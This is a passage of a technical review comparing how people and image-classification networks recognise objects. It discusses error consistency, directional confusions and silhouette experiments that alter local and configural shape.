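The researchers also tested CORnet-S, whose designers had modelled it on the primate visual system and called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream" (the chain of brain areas that recognises objects). CORnet-S is recurrent (some of its layers process their own output again). It led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well their activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates looking at the same images. On cue-conflict images, CORnet-S agreed with each person less than any two people agreed with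 each other. Its kappa with people was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's, while its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the sixteen networks are "very likely implementing different strategies", with the difference narrowing only for silhouettes. They also concluded that the networks' strategies are fairly similar to one another, regardless of architecture. Both conclusions are based only on the answers that people and networks gave. The researchers also compared kappa with the networks' Brain-Score results, some of which are based on internal activity, and found at most a weak relationship.

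### How much the accuracy gap explains

People and networks differed greatly in accuracy on two of the three sets of pictures. The last column below gives the exact ceiling for ResNet-50 and a person of average accuracy.

| Pictures | Number | People correct | Networks correct | ResNet-50 correct | Highest possible kappa, ResNet-50 with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 1,280 | 78% | 18% | 18% | 0.12 |
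| Line drawings | 160 | 87% | 23% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 75% | 45% | 54% | 0.56 |

On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's kappa with people could not have come close to the 0.331 between people, whichever images it failed on. Its kappa of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible. Two of the people, with accuracies of 84 and 76 per cent, could have reached 0.75. Working backwards from the averages suggests that people named the shape in roughly 90 per cent of the images where ResNet-50 also named it, and in 75 per cent of the rest. Some of the same cue-conflict images therefore seem to be easy for both people and ResNet-50, although kappa makes this overlap look negligible.

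Kappa was bound to be near zero on line drawings. Qian and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that kappa was low wherever the accuracy gap between people and networks was large. They conclude that this gap is at least part of the reason for the low consistency between the two.

The silhouettes are the most informative of the three sets because kappa had room to vary, but the highest kappa a network could reach also depended on its accuracy. The weakest network, a version of SqueezeNet, named 24 per cent of the silhouettes and could have reached at most 0.19 with an average person, while ResNet-152 named 56 per cent and could have reached 0.60. Some of the rise in kappa with ImageNet accuracy may come from this higher limit rather than from more human-like errors. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.195 on cue-conflict images for a network that the researchers had trained to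 rely on shape.

People correctly name 87 per cent of the line drawings, compared with 14 per cent for ResNet-50. This gap in accuracy is enough to show that the network differs from people, and the pattern of errors adds very little further evidence.

### Copied answers and noisy estimates

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more concrete meaning. In their model, one observer is right or wrong whenever the other is on a share *q* of the trials, because it copies the other, and answers independently on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, kappa equals *q*.

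In this case, the observers agree on every copied trial and on a proportion *E* of the others, so their total agreement is *q* + (1 − *q*)*E*. Subtracting *E* leaves *q*(1 − *E*), and dividing by 1 − *E* gives *q*.

If the accuracies differ, kappa is *q* multiplied by 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *E*), where *p*₁ is the accuracy of the observer whose answers the other copies. In the silhouette example, a kappa of 0.17 could mean that the network copies the person on 21 per cent of trials, or that the person copies the network on 16 per cent. The extra factor is exactly 1 when *p*₁ is 0.5. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who compare several networks with people choose pictures that people get right half the time. Kappa then has the same meaning for every network, whatever its accuracy. (Their more general rule of thumb is an accuracy of around 75 per cent, and no more than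 90.)

They also ask how precisely an experiment can measure kappa, a question earlier studies often neglected. To find out, they use *bootstrapping*. They draw trials at random from the recorded data, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original experiment, and then recalculate kappa. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval.

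In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval for one pair of observers was about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Since intervals shrink with the square root of the number of trials, a set of 160 line drawings would give an interval about 0.3 wide. Averaging over ten people narrows the interval, but a kappa between one network and one person on 160 pictures is a very rough estimate. Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer. Of the three sets in the table, only the cue-conflict images meet this standard.

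Klein and colleagues then bootstrapped the results of the 2021 study, which had tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered images. People were still more consistent with one another than any model was with people, but each model's interval overlapped its neighbour's in the ranking. The broad order was fairly stable. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones was 0.88, so about 94 per cent of pairs of models kept their order. On Brain-Score, where they had to simulate individual trials from published scores, any of the top ten models could have been second best.

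So too few trials don't explain why kappa is lower between people and networks than between pairs of people. Bootstrapping doesn't remove the effect of differences in accuracy, however, and Klein and colleagues point out that pairs of people tend to be better matched in accuracy, which favours a higher kappa between them. The gap in kappa also persists in networks newer than those of 2020. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer models and people.

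People also differ considerably from one another. In the grouping study, *More Accurate, Less Human*, the average kappa between two people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a kappa of 0.2 would be far below the average but still within the range of human pairs.

### Why networks agree with one another

The ceiling matters much less when two networks are compared, because their accuracies are usually similar. But *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) argues that networks may agree because of the pictures rather than a shared strategy.

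They first trained thirteen kinds of network on ImageNet, most of them versions of ResNet-18, varying such things as the starting weights, the order of the images or the architecture. The kappa with the original network was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made no more difference than allowing tiny random variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

They then compared eleven very different models, including one trained without labels and one that sees only small patches of the image. For 46.0 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs, at least ten of the models were right, and for another 11.5 per cent, at least ten were wrong. Meding and colleagues call the first group "trivial" and the second "impossible". Only the remaining 42.5 per cent could reveal much about how the models differ.

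A mixture like this raises kappa because the formula for expected agreement uses only each observer's overall accuracy and doesn't account for some pictures being easy for everyone. Suppose two networks are always right on the trivial images, always wrong on the impossible ones, and guess independently on the rest, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Their accuracies are both about 67 per cent, so the expected agreement is 56 per cent. They agree on 79 per cent of the images, which gives a kappa of 0.52, even though their answers are independent on every image where they could differ.

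When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, the kappas between models fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They argue that removing images on which all models agree doesn't have to lower agreement, since any two models could still agree on the images that remain.

This answer is only partly convincing. With just two networks, removing every image on which they agree would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with eleven networks but in the same direction, because at least some of them differ on every image that remains. Choosing the images with one group of networks and calculating kappa for another would avoid the problem.

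A separate experiment supports their case without any selection. They made a dataset of random noise in which the 100 classes differed only in how strongly the pixels varied. Networks trained on it had similarly high kappas with one another. The images contained no objects or shapes to recognise, so networks can have a high kappa without sharing any representation of shape.

It is less clear what makes a photograph impossible for networks. Nine people saw pairs of photographs, one trivial and one impossible, and picked the one that networks find harder 81 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, photographs with several kinds of object, no main object or an odd presentation were more often impossible. The networks' average accuracy was 61 per cent on photographs people judged normal and 34 per cent on those they judged very odd. Clutter can't explain shared errors on silhouettes, which show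 a single object, but an unusual viewpoint could. Meding and colleagues suggest that silhouettes and similar test sets may also contain many trivial and impossible pictures, but they didn't test this.

If some pictures are easy or hard for everyone, that raises kappa, so shared difficulty doesn't explain the low kappas between people and networks. Shared difficulty mainly weakens the second conclusion of *Beyond accuracy*, that different networks have similar strategies.

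### Checking the readout and the internal activity

Qian and colleagues found that the readout was another source of agreement between networks. On line drawings, averaging the fine-class probabilities, as Geirhos and colleagues had done, made the networks strongly favour a few of the sixteen answers.

A shared preference of this kind can produce a high kappa by itself. If ten of 160 drawings show bottles, two networks that answer "bottle" every time are both right on those ten and wrong on the other 150. Their kappa is 1 whether or not they represent a truck or a dog in the same way.

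To test this, Qian and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each network's last layer before the readout, using the line drawings. The new readouts were more accurate and less biased, and the kappas between networks fell significantly. Some of this drop could be noise, since each classifier had fewer than 160 drawings to learn from. But the internal representations had not changed, so at least part of the original agreement must have come from how the networks' answers were read out.

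They also compared internal activity in networks and macaques more directly. For each pair of classes, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along this direction indicates how strongly the activity favours one class over the other. They did the same with recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. The recordings covered about 100 neurons per animal in the visual areas V4 and IT. They then correlated the positions of the same images in different systems. A bias towards one answer shifts the boundary between the classes but doesn't change the images' positions, so it doesn't affect this correlation.

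The correlation was about 0.57 between the two macaques and averaged 0.29 between the macaques and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Pairs of networks were about as similar as the two macaques. When Qian and colleagues trained classifiers on the same activity and calculated kappa from their answers, it was 0.22 for the two macaques, 0.23 for pairs of networks and 0.13 for networks with macaques. The difference between networks and macaques therefore remained, but the networks no longer stood out for agreeing with one another.

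This is the closest check so far on what the kappa results suggested, but it has limits. The sample is small, at two macaques and 200 neurons, and results from macaques may not apply to people. Raw pixels correlated with the two macaques at 0.15 and 0.20, so the networks' 0.29 is a modest improvement over unprocessed images. The images varied in surface, background and viewpoint as well as shape, so the difference could lie in how the networks represent any of these.

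### Which wrong answer

Kappa treats all wrong answers alike. If a person calls the elephant-skinned cat a dog and a network calls it an elephant, kappa counts this as agreement, even though the person has probably confused two similar outlines while the network has relied on the skin texture. The networks failed to name the shape in 82 per cent of the cue-conflict images, so kappa leaves out most of what their answers could reveal about shape and texture.

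Klein and colleagues mention a variant by Goel and colleagues that compares the observers' answers, so two mistakes count as agreement only if they are the same. This also lowers the agreement expected by chance. In the silhouette example, two independent observers would both be wrong on 11.5 per cent of the pictures. If they spread their mistakes evenly over the fifteen wrong classes, they would give the same wrong answer on less than 1 per cent of all the pictures, and the expected agreement would fall from 0.52 to 0.41. The variant still reduces each pair of observers to a single number, so it can't show whether they mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats.

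## Confusions that run in one direction

The invented observer labeled nine of 50 cats as elephants but only three of 50 elephants as cats. This is a *directional confusion*, in which an observer mistakes one class for another more often than the reverse. Error consistency does not measure this difference, and many methods that turn confusions into similarities average the two directions. If the difference reflects how the observer represents the two classes, these methods discard useful evidence.

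### Similarity with a direction

People say that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely the reverse. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that people also judge the ellipse to be more similar to the circle than the circle is to the ellipse. In his account, a variant resembles the standard example more than the standard resembles the variant.

Tversky described each object by the set of its features. If A and B are the features of objects *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

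*S*(*a*, *b*) = *θ* *f*(A ∩ B) − *α* *f*(A − B) − *β* *f*(B − A)

The terms cover the features the two objects share, those only *a* has and those only *b* has. The function *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and *θ*, *α* and *β* are weights. Someone comparing *a* with *b* may attend more to the features of *a*, which makes *α* larger than *β*.

A block letter F, for example, has three strokes, and an E has the same three plus one more. Suppose each stroke counts as 1, *θ* is 1, *α* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.2. The similarity of F to E is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. (Tversky also used block letters as an illustration, but he warned that a list of strokes isn't an adequate description of a shape, and that more global properties such as symmetry should be included.)

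No map of distances can reproduce this asymmetry, because the distance from E to F equals the distance from F to E, however many dimensions the map has. A similarity that depends only on distance, such as Shepard's *e*^(−*d*), must therefore be the same in both directions.

Response bias can also make recognition errors run in one direction, as in the similarity-choice model. Such errors are therefore evidence against a distance-based representation only if bias can't explain them.

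### Breadth and strength

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) uses two measures to compare directional confusions in people and networks. *Breadth* is the share of class pairs in which the two directions differ at all. *Strength* is the average size of the difference among those pairs. The hypothetical observer below sees 100 images from each of four classes.

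| True class | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Answer "elephant" | Answer "bottle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Dog | 11 | 70 | 12 | 7 |
| Elephant | 8 | 14 | 70 | 8 |
| Bottle | 9 | 9 | 12 | 70 |

The observer calls 14 per cent of cats "dog" and 11 per cent of dogs "cat", a difference of 0.03. The other five pairs differ by 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. Since all six pairs differ, breadth is 1. Strength is the average of the six differences, 0.16 / 6, or about 0.027.

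Another observer might call 40 per cent of cats, elephants and bottles "dog" and make no other mistakes. They would also get 70 per cent of the images right. Only the three of the six pairs that include dogs have more errors in one direction than the other, so breadth is 0.5, but strength is 0.4. Response bias alone could produce nearly the same matrix. If every pair of classes has a similarity of 0.05, the bias towards "dog" only needs to be about fifteen times the bias towards each of the other answers.

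Caglar and colleagues applied these measures to the data Geirhos and colleagues published with *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. The data include about 83,000 human trials with photographs from the sixteen categories, under twelve kinds of distortion such as low contrast, blur, random noise and rotation. People and each network have a separate confusion matrix for each level of each distortion.

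On average, people's errors were directional in about 85 of the 120 class pairs (a breadth of 0.712), by four percentage points (a strength of 0.042). The networks' errors were directional in fewer pairs, about 64 (0.535), but by a larger margin of fourteen points (0.141).

The network averages mostly describe versions of ResNet-50 trained on distorted images, which account for about 1,220 of the 1,569 network matrices. The averages also appear to include 40 matrices in which a network gave practically the same answer to every picture. Such a matrix has a breadth of 15/120, or 0.125, and a strength of 1. Leaving these out would lower the networks' average strength to about 0.12, still nearly three times the human value.

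Three standard networks, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, allow a fairer comparison because they were tested at the same 81 distortion levels as people and had similar average accuracy. The table also includes two smaller groups of networks trained on distorted images.

| Observers | Breadth | Strength | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 | 56% |
| Three standard networks | 0.45–0.46 | 0.12–0.15 | 50–52% |
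| Networks trained on a single distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 | 79% |
| Networks trained on a mixture of noises | 0.58 | 0.025 | 78% |

The standard networks tended to give the same few wrong answers, but these answers changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 tended to answer "dog" when the distortion scrambled local parts of the picture, "bottle", "chair" or "clock" when only fine detail remained, and "dog" or "keyboard" in random noise. People's most common wrong answer changed less from one distortion to another.

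Caglar and colleagues interpret the contrast as a difference in what people and networks assume about ambiguous images. They suggest that people's errors follow graded similarities between many classes, while networks rely on a few dominant boundaries. But the breadth and strength measures don't correct for response bias, and a preference that changes with the distortion resembles the behavior of the networks that answered "bottle" to almost every noisy photograph. The readout could therefore explain much of the difference.

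### Training on distorted images

Networks trained on a single distortion or a mixture of noises were slightly below people in strength but still well below them in breadth. Caglar and colleagues conclude that this training produces a third pattern, narrow and weak, instead of the broad and weak pattern found in people.

Some of this may be because these networks make fewer errors, misclassifying 21 to 23 per cent of the images compared with 44 per cent for people. Strength is a difference between shares of all images, so it tends to shrink when there are fewer errors. Dividing average strength by the average error rate gives about 0.14 for the single-distortion networks, 0.11 for the noise-mixture networks and 0.10 for people. The networks' errors are therefore at least as directional as people's, relative to how often each fails. Fewer errors also leave more pairs with no confusions in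 either direction, which lowers breadth.

The comparison also mixes different conditions. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same data, could match each of these groups with people at only 33 distortion levels. At those levels, the networks were more accurate than people by a median of 12 to 18 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap between the overall averages.

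### How the number of trials affects the measures

Breadth counts a pair as directional if the two proportions differ by any amount. If an observer calls 7 of 100 cats "dog" and 6 of 100 dogs "cat", that pair counts in full. Since chance alone usually produces some difference, breadth rises with the number of trials.

Caglar and colleagues tested this by cutting the pooled human data to the number of trials one person completed. Median breadth fell to 0.33, close to the 0.32 for individual people and below the 0.45 for standard networks. They therefore treat the pooled breadth as a property of the group. But they don't report how many trials the networks' matrices were based on in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap in breadth between people and networks is real.

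The difference in strength is more convincing. Strengths for individual people were between 0.024 and 0.043, all well below the standard networks' range. Small samples tend to exaggerate the differences that remain, so having fewer trials per person would have raised these values and narrowed the gap.

The problem also affects a second comparison, which uses fifteen newer networks and a separate set of human data from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The networks' matrices had too few errors at each distortion level, so the researchers pooled the levels of each distortion, which gave about 308 trials per class for people and 77 for each network. They warn in their appendix that sparse data lower breadth and raise strength, but they don't reduce the human data to 77 trials per class.

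This comparison also includes an overall asymmetry index, ‖*C*₀ − *C*₀ᵀ‖ / ‖*C*₀‖. Here *C*₀ is the confusion matrix with the correct answers removed, *C*₀ᵀ is that matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The index is 0 if every confusion is equally common in both directions, and √2 (about 1.41) if every confusion occurs in only one direction.

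The last two rows of the table below describe an invented observer who gets 62 per cent of the images right and spreads errors evenly over the fifteen wrong answers, so any asymmetry in these rows comes from chance.

| Observers | Breadth | Strength | Asymmetry index | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.022 | 0.88 | 62% |
| Vision transformers, including CLIP | 0.47 | 0.059 | 1.33 | 71% |
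| Semi-supervised networks | 0.45 | 0.060 | 1.33 | 70% |
| Self-supervised networks | 0.55 | 0.064 | 1.30 | 65% |
| Large convolutional networks | 0.58 | 0.050 | 1.24 | 67% |
| Networks trained to rely on shape | 0.65 | 0.055 | 1.22 | 62% |
| BagNets, which see only small patches | 0.72 | 0.090 | 1.28 | 39% |
| Invented observer, 308 trials per class | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.47 | 62% |
| Invented observer, 77 trials per class | 0.79 | 0.025 | 0.82 | 62% |

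With 308 trials, the invented observer has almost the same breadth as people, even though it has no directional tendency. High breadth is therefore weak evidence of many real asymmetries, and mainly shows that errors are spread across many different answers. Among the networks, breadth tends to rise as accuracy falls, and the BagNets have both the highest breadth and by far the lowest accuracy.

Cutting the trials to 77 lowers the invented observer's breadth by 0.11, more than doubles its strength and raises its asymmetry index by 0.35. Caglar and colleagues regard the index as robust to sparse data, but in this example cutting the trials changes it by as much as the gap between people and the shape-trained networks. The effect on real data could be larger or smaller, because real errors aren't spread evenly. Reducing the human data to 77 trials would show how large it is.

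Unequal trial counts also make the reported gaps between these networks and people in breadth and asymmetry hard to trust at face value. As a group, the networks have a breadth of 0.495 and an asymmetry index of 1.302, compared with 0.923 and 0.882 for people. Their strengths are still at least twice what the invented observer gets by chance at 77 trials. Several of the networks, including CLIP (trained to match images with captions), rank among the most human-like on error consistency. That is compatible with the gaps, because a network can fail on the same pictures as people while giving different wrong answers.

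Caglar and colleagues also gave three networks distorted ImageNet photographs from all 1,000 classes. They measured how many different wrong answers each class effectively received, counting rare ones less. The networks scored between 4 and 24, while a simulated observer with the same error rate but diffuse errors scored about 46. There are no human data for this test, and anyone who tends to mistake one dog breed for another would probably also score below 46.

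### From confusions to costs

The rate-distortion analysis treats an observer as a noisy channel from picture to answer. With sixteen equally common classes, the answer carries at most 4 bits of information about the true class. If some mistakes are worse than others, an observer that can keep only a little information does best by using it to avoid the worse ones.

Caglar and colleagues don't know what each confusion costs an observer, so they infer the costs from the errors. They search for a matrix of costs *ρ*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the true class and *y* the answer, that would lead an efficient observer to make roughly the confusions in the data. Such an observer gives answer *y* with probability

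*q*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*y*) *e*^(−*λρ*(*x*, *y*))

Here *p*(*y*) is how often the observer gives answer *y* overall, and *λ* sets how strongly the observer avoids costly errors. Rare confusions generally get high costs. The formula has the same form as the similarity-choice model, with *p*(*y*) in place of the bias, but the cost of calling a cat "dog" can differ from the cost of calling a dog "cat".

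The researchers then keep the costs fixed and vary *λ* from 0.001 to 1,000, recording how much information the observer keeps and the average cost of its errors. They plot one against the other and summarise the resulting curve by its typical slope, its curvature (how much the slope varies along the curve) and the area under it. High curvature suggests performance would collapse abruptly as information is lost, and a larger area means the observer keeps more information at a given level of cost.

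At first, these summaries seem closely related to directional confusion. Greater asymmetry went with a smaller area in the standard networks (correlations of about −0.4) and in the large group trained on distorted images (−0.73). But asymmetry and the shape of the curve both depend on accuracy. When the researchers compared systems at the same distortion level and controlled for accuracy, no group kept a reliable link between asymmetry and either slope or curvature. (Networks trained on a single distortion kept a link with slope, but it was no longer significant with a narrower range of *λ*.)

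The link with area disappeared in people and in the standard networks. In the large distortion-trained group it reversed, so greater asymmetry now went with a larger area. Among the newer networks, only the BagNets still showed a link. The accuracy-controlled results don't support the companion paper, which cites this work as showing that concentrated errors predict efficiency and curvature beyond accuracy.

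The case for a link independent of accuracy therefore relies mainly on simulations. Caglar and colleagues invented cost matrices with either many weak asymmetries or a few strong ones. When they controlled for accuracy, increasing the asymmetry enlarged the area for the first kind of matrix and reduced it for the second, in all 15 settings they tried. The simulations show that how costs are organised can affect the curve, but they don't show that people and networks have these two kinds of costs.

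The simulations also revealed a problem with inferring costs from errors. When costs had many weak asymmetries, the median correlation between the directional part of the inferred costs and the true one was at most 0.44. When they had a few strong asymmetries, it was close to zero, even with 1,000 trials per class. So for the networks, whose errors look most like the second kind, the inferred costs reveal almost nothing about direction. (Breadth and strength come straight from the confusion matrix and don't have this problem.)

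### What symmetrising a matrix loses

To draw a map of distances between categories, researchers must first combine the two error rates for each pair into a single number, and the result depends on how they do it. Suppose an observer calls 40 per cent of cats "dog" but never calls a dog "cat". Averaging the two rates gives 20 per cent, the same as for an observer who makes each error 20 per cent of the time, and suggests that cats and dogs look fairly alike. The similarity-choice formula multiplies the rates instead, which gives a similarity of zero.

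Caglar and colleagues estimated how much asymmetry affects the rate-distortion curve by copying one half of each confusion matrix onto the other, using 27 matrices each from people, ResNet-152 and a network trained on a single distortion. The curvature rose by a median factor of about 1.7 for people, 3.9 for ResNet-152 and 1.4 for the specialised network. They conclude that symmetrising a matrix affects the result, especially when errors are concentrated in a few answers.

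Symmetrising clearly discards information, but these figures are weaker evidence of how much it changes the curve. They come from curves rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the differences weren't significant on the original scale. The copying also removed only about half of ResNet-152's asymmetry, because it made the counts symmetric but left the classes with different totals.

### Looking inside the networks

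Caglar and colleagues suggest that broad, weak asymmetries would fit a representation in which classes gradually blend into one another. They suggest that concentrated errors would fit one in which many images collapse towards a few classes. They call testing this link an open research direction.

The companion paper comes closest to such a test. For each of fifteen networks, Caglar and colleagues averaged the activity over all images in each of sixteen classes and measured the distances between the averages. In the layer just before the readout, these distances had a median correlation of 0.08 with the inferred costs. The correlation was positive for every network, but the median accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in rank. The distance between two classes is also the same in both directions, and the researchers compared the distances with only one half of the cost matrix,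 so the test provides no evidence about direction.

The relationship between the area under the curve and the average distance between classes grew stronger as the distortion increased. The correlation in the same layer was 0.41 after controlling for accuracy. The main text reports a correlation near zero in earlier layers, but a supplementary table gives 0.16, 0.39 and 0.45, so the claim that it is specific to deep layers is doubtful. The average distance also can't show which classes are close together or which one the observer mistakes for the other.

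Even a complete set of distances between class averages might not explain why a network mistakes one class for another more often than the reverse. Suppose a network places images along a single line, with cats averaging 0 and dogs averaging 4, and labels everything above 2 a dog. If both classes follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, the network labels 16 per cent of cats "dog" but only 2 per cent of dogs "cat". This asymmetry comes from the representation, in which cats are more spread out than dogs.

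If both classes instead have a standard deviation of 2 and the boundary is at 1, the network classifies 31 per cent of cats as dogs and 7 per cent of dogs as cats. The direction of the confusion then comes from the readout. The class averages are 4 apart in both cases, so distinguishing the two explanations requires the activity for individual images and the position of the boundary.

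## Silhouettes with rearranged parts and altered outlines

Most pairs of classes differ in both local and configural shape, so a confusion matrix rarely shows which kind an observer relied on. A more direct test is to change one kind of shape in an object the observer recognises, keep the other kind intact, and see whether the answer changes.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged the parts of silhouettes and altered their outlines in the last of five experiments in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. The first four tested whether networks can recognise objects without their usual surface texture, and the errors suggested what to change in the fifth.

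### Textured silhouettes, glass, outlines and plain silhouettes

The experiments used AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. The table shows how often the correct label, judged by shape, was the network's most probable label or among its five most probable out of 1,000.

| Pictures | Number | VGG-19, first choice | VGG-19, top five | AlexNet, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 | Not tested |
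| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 | 15 |

In the first set, which included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, VGG-19's first choice matched the shape five times, the texture four times and neither 31 times. Its top three answers for an aeroplane covered in otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". VGG-19 gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only three of 20 animals.

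Answers for the glass figurines included "web site" for a goose and "can opener" for a polar bear. Many of the wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware, so the surface probably influenced the answers strongly. VGG-19 included "grand piano" in its top five answers for one glass piano, but it failed on five others with a similar overall shape.

VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the 40 outline drawings, and "corkscrew" first or second for ten. Baker and colleagues suggest that thin black lines on white look locally like a photograph of an addressed envelope.

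For each outline, they also compared the correct label's probability with the average probability of the 19 other labels in its set, either animals or manufactured objects. The correct label's probability was higher for 22 of the 40 outlines, which they regard as chance because they expect a label to be above average half the time.

That expectation is probably wrong. Suppose one of twenty labels has a probability of 1 per cent and the rest have 0.01 per cent each. Only the first is above the average of the others, so a label picked at random would be above average one time in twenty. If VGG-19's probabilities were anywhere near this uneven, then 22 out of 40 is far better than chance, and the outlines affected the output even though the answers were wrong.

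Black silhouettes were much easier, as Kubilius and colleagues had found. VGG-19 recognised 13 of the 20 manufactured objects and seven of the 20 animals. It mislabelled an electric guitar as "shovel", "hatchet" or "assault rifle". For a bear drawn with mostly straight edges, its top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". A bear and a warplane have very different overall shapes, but this drawing shared the plane's straight edges and short curves.

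Baker and colleagues proposed that networks recognise short stretches of outline without registering how they fit together. This would also explain why networks did better on manufactured objects than on animals. The claw of a hammer is distinctive by itself, while animals often differ mainly in proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body. But the hypothesis needed a separate test, because it is easy to find a local resemblance after seeing the wrong answer, and some errors, such as AlexNet calling a lion "goose", have no obvious explanation.

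### Moving the parts and serrating the outline

The fifth experiment used silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin, all of which VGG-19 had recognised. In one version, Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts while keeping most of the local curves. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge.

Ten students saw the rearranged objects and ten others saw the sawtooth ones, mixed in with 24 intact silhouettes of other objects. Each picture appeared for one second, and the students wrote down what it showed. They then did the task again with unlimited time.

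| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% (other objects) | 95% (other objects) |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Sawtooth outline | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The text of the paper gives 23 per cent for rearranged parts at one second. The scores it lists for the six objects average 28 per cent, which is also the figure in its abstract.)

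Rearranging the parts of the silhouettes prevented most people from recognizing them but hardly affected VGG-19. When the outlines were serrated instead, the network failed and people were hardly affected. VGG-19 often labeled the serrated objects as curly-coated dogs such as poodles, presumably because a jagged edge looks like fur.

The abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that the networks gave rearranged objects the same labels as ordinary ones. Only VGG-19 was tested. "Shirt" dropped out of its top five labels, although "sweatshirt" remained, and the correct labels were on average 2.26 times as probable for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones. This drop could mean that the arrangement had some influence, or it could come from new corners and edges created by moving the parts.

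People also had a harder task than VGG-19, since they gave one answer while the network had five chances to be right. They could also decide that a rearranged violin was no longer a violin, whereas VGG-19 has no label for a broken violin. Every student remarked that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of their class, and one reported seeing "some pieces of a broken guitar". Some of the human errors may therefore reflect what people were willing to call the object rather than a failure to recognise its parts.

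The sawtooth comparison doesn't have this problem, because people did well with one guess while VGG-19 failed with five. But it shows only that changing local shape is enough to make the network misclassify an image. VGG-19 might represent the correct arrangement of the violin's parts and still classify it as a poodle if its readout gives more weight to furry edges.

Baker and colleagues concluded that networks have access to some local shape but "no access to global object shapes". The first claim is well supported, but the second goes beyond the evidence because they measured only output probabilities. Those can't show whether a network lacks information about how an object's parts are arranged or has that information but doesn't use it.

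They were aware of this difficulty, which they call the latency problem. A network might capture shape without showing it because other information dominates the decision. They removed the texture so that less information could outweigh shape. But every silhouette still contains local shape, which can outweigh the arrangement of the parts just as texture can outweigh shape as a whole.

### Flipping half of an animal

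Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used a subtler rearrangement. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. The head may then face one way and the legs the other, but almost all of the local outline is preserved, though mirrored in the lower half. York University's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) calls these pictures "Frankensteins".

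The flip made the animals harder for people to recognise but not for the networks, and Baker and Elder concluded that the networks are insensitive to an object's configuration. Unlike the rearranged violin, a flipped animal is still a single closed figure, so people are less likely to dismiss it as a heap of pieces. The raw data, which Baker (2022) published separately in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*, also include fragmented silhouettes, so readers can compare the effect of a wrong arrangement with that of simply breaking the object up.

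One objection is that flipping doesn't change a symmetrical shape, such as an animal seen head-on. Suppose a quarter of the silhouettes are symmetrical and flipping lowers an observer's accuracy on the rest from 80 to 40 per cent. Accuracy on the symmetrical ones would stay at 80, so overall accuracy would fall by 30 points instead of 40. Symmetry can't explain why flipping affected people and not networks, because both saw the same animals, but it does make a small effect on the networks easier to miss.

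A more serious limitation is that the flip preserves the arrangement within each half. A standing deer's antlers, ears and muzzle stay in the same positions relative to one another, so a network that relied on the layout of the head would be unaffected, even though that layout is configural shape. The result therefore shows only that the networks make little use of how the two halves fit together, not that they are insensitive to configuration in general. The anagram test avoids both problems because it arranges the same pieces into two different objects, and an observer who ignores the arrangement can't name both correctly.

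### Changes that alter a relation

Moving a part always changes its position, but it doesn't always change its relation to the other parts. If a short bar lies just above a long one, raising the short bar by a centimetre leaves it above the long one, but lowering it by the same distance may put it below.

In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) used this distinction to compare people with convolutional networks trained to classify objects. When they controlled the changes precisely, the number of changed relations best predicted people's behaviour, whereas the networks were equally sensitive to all the changes.

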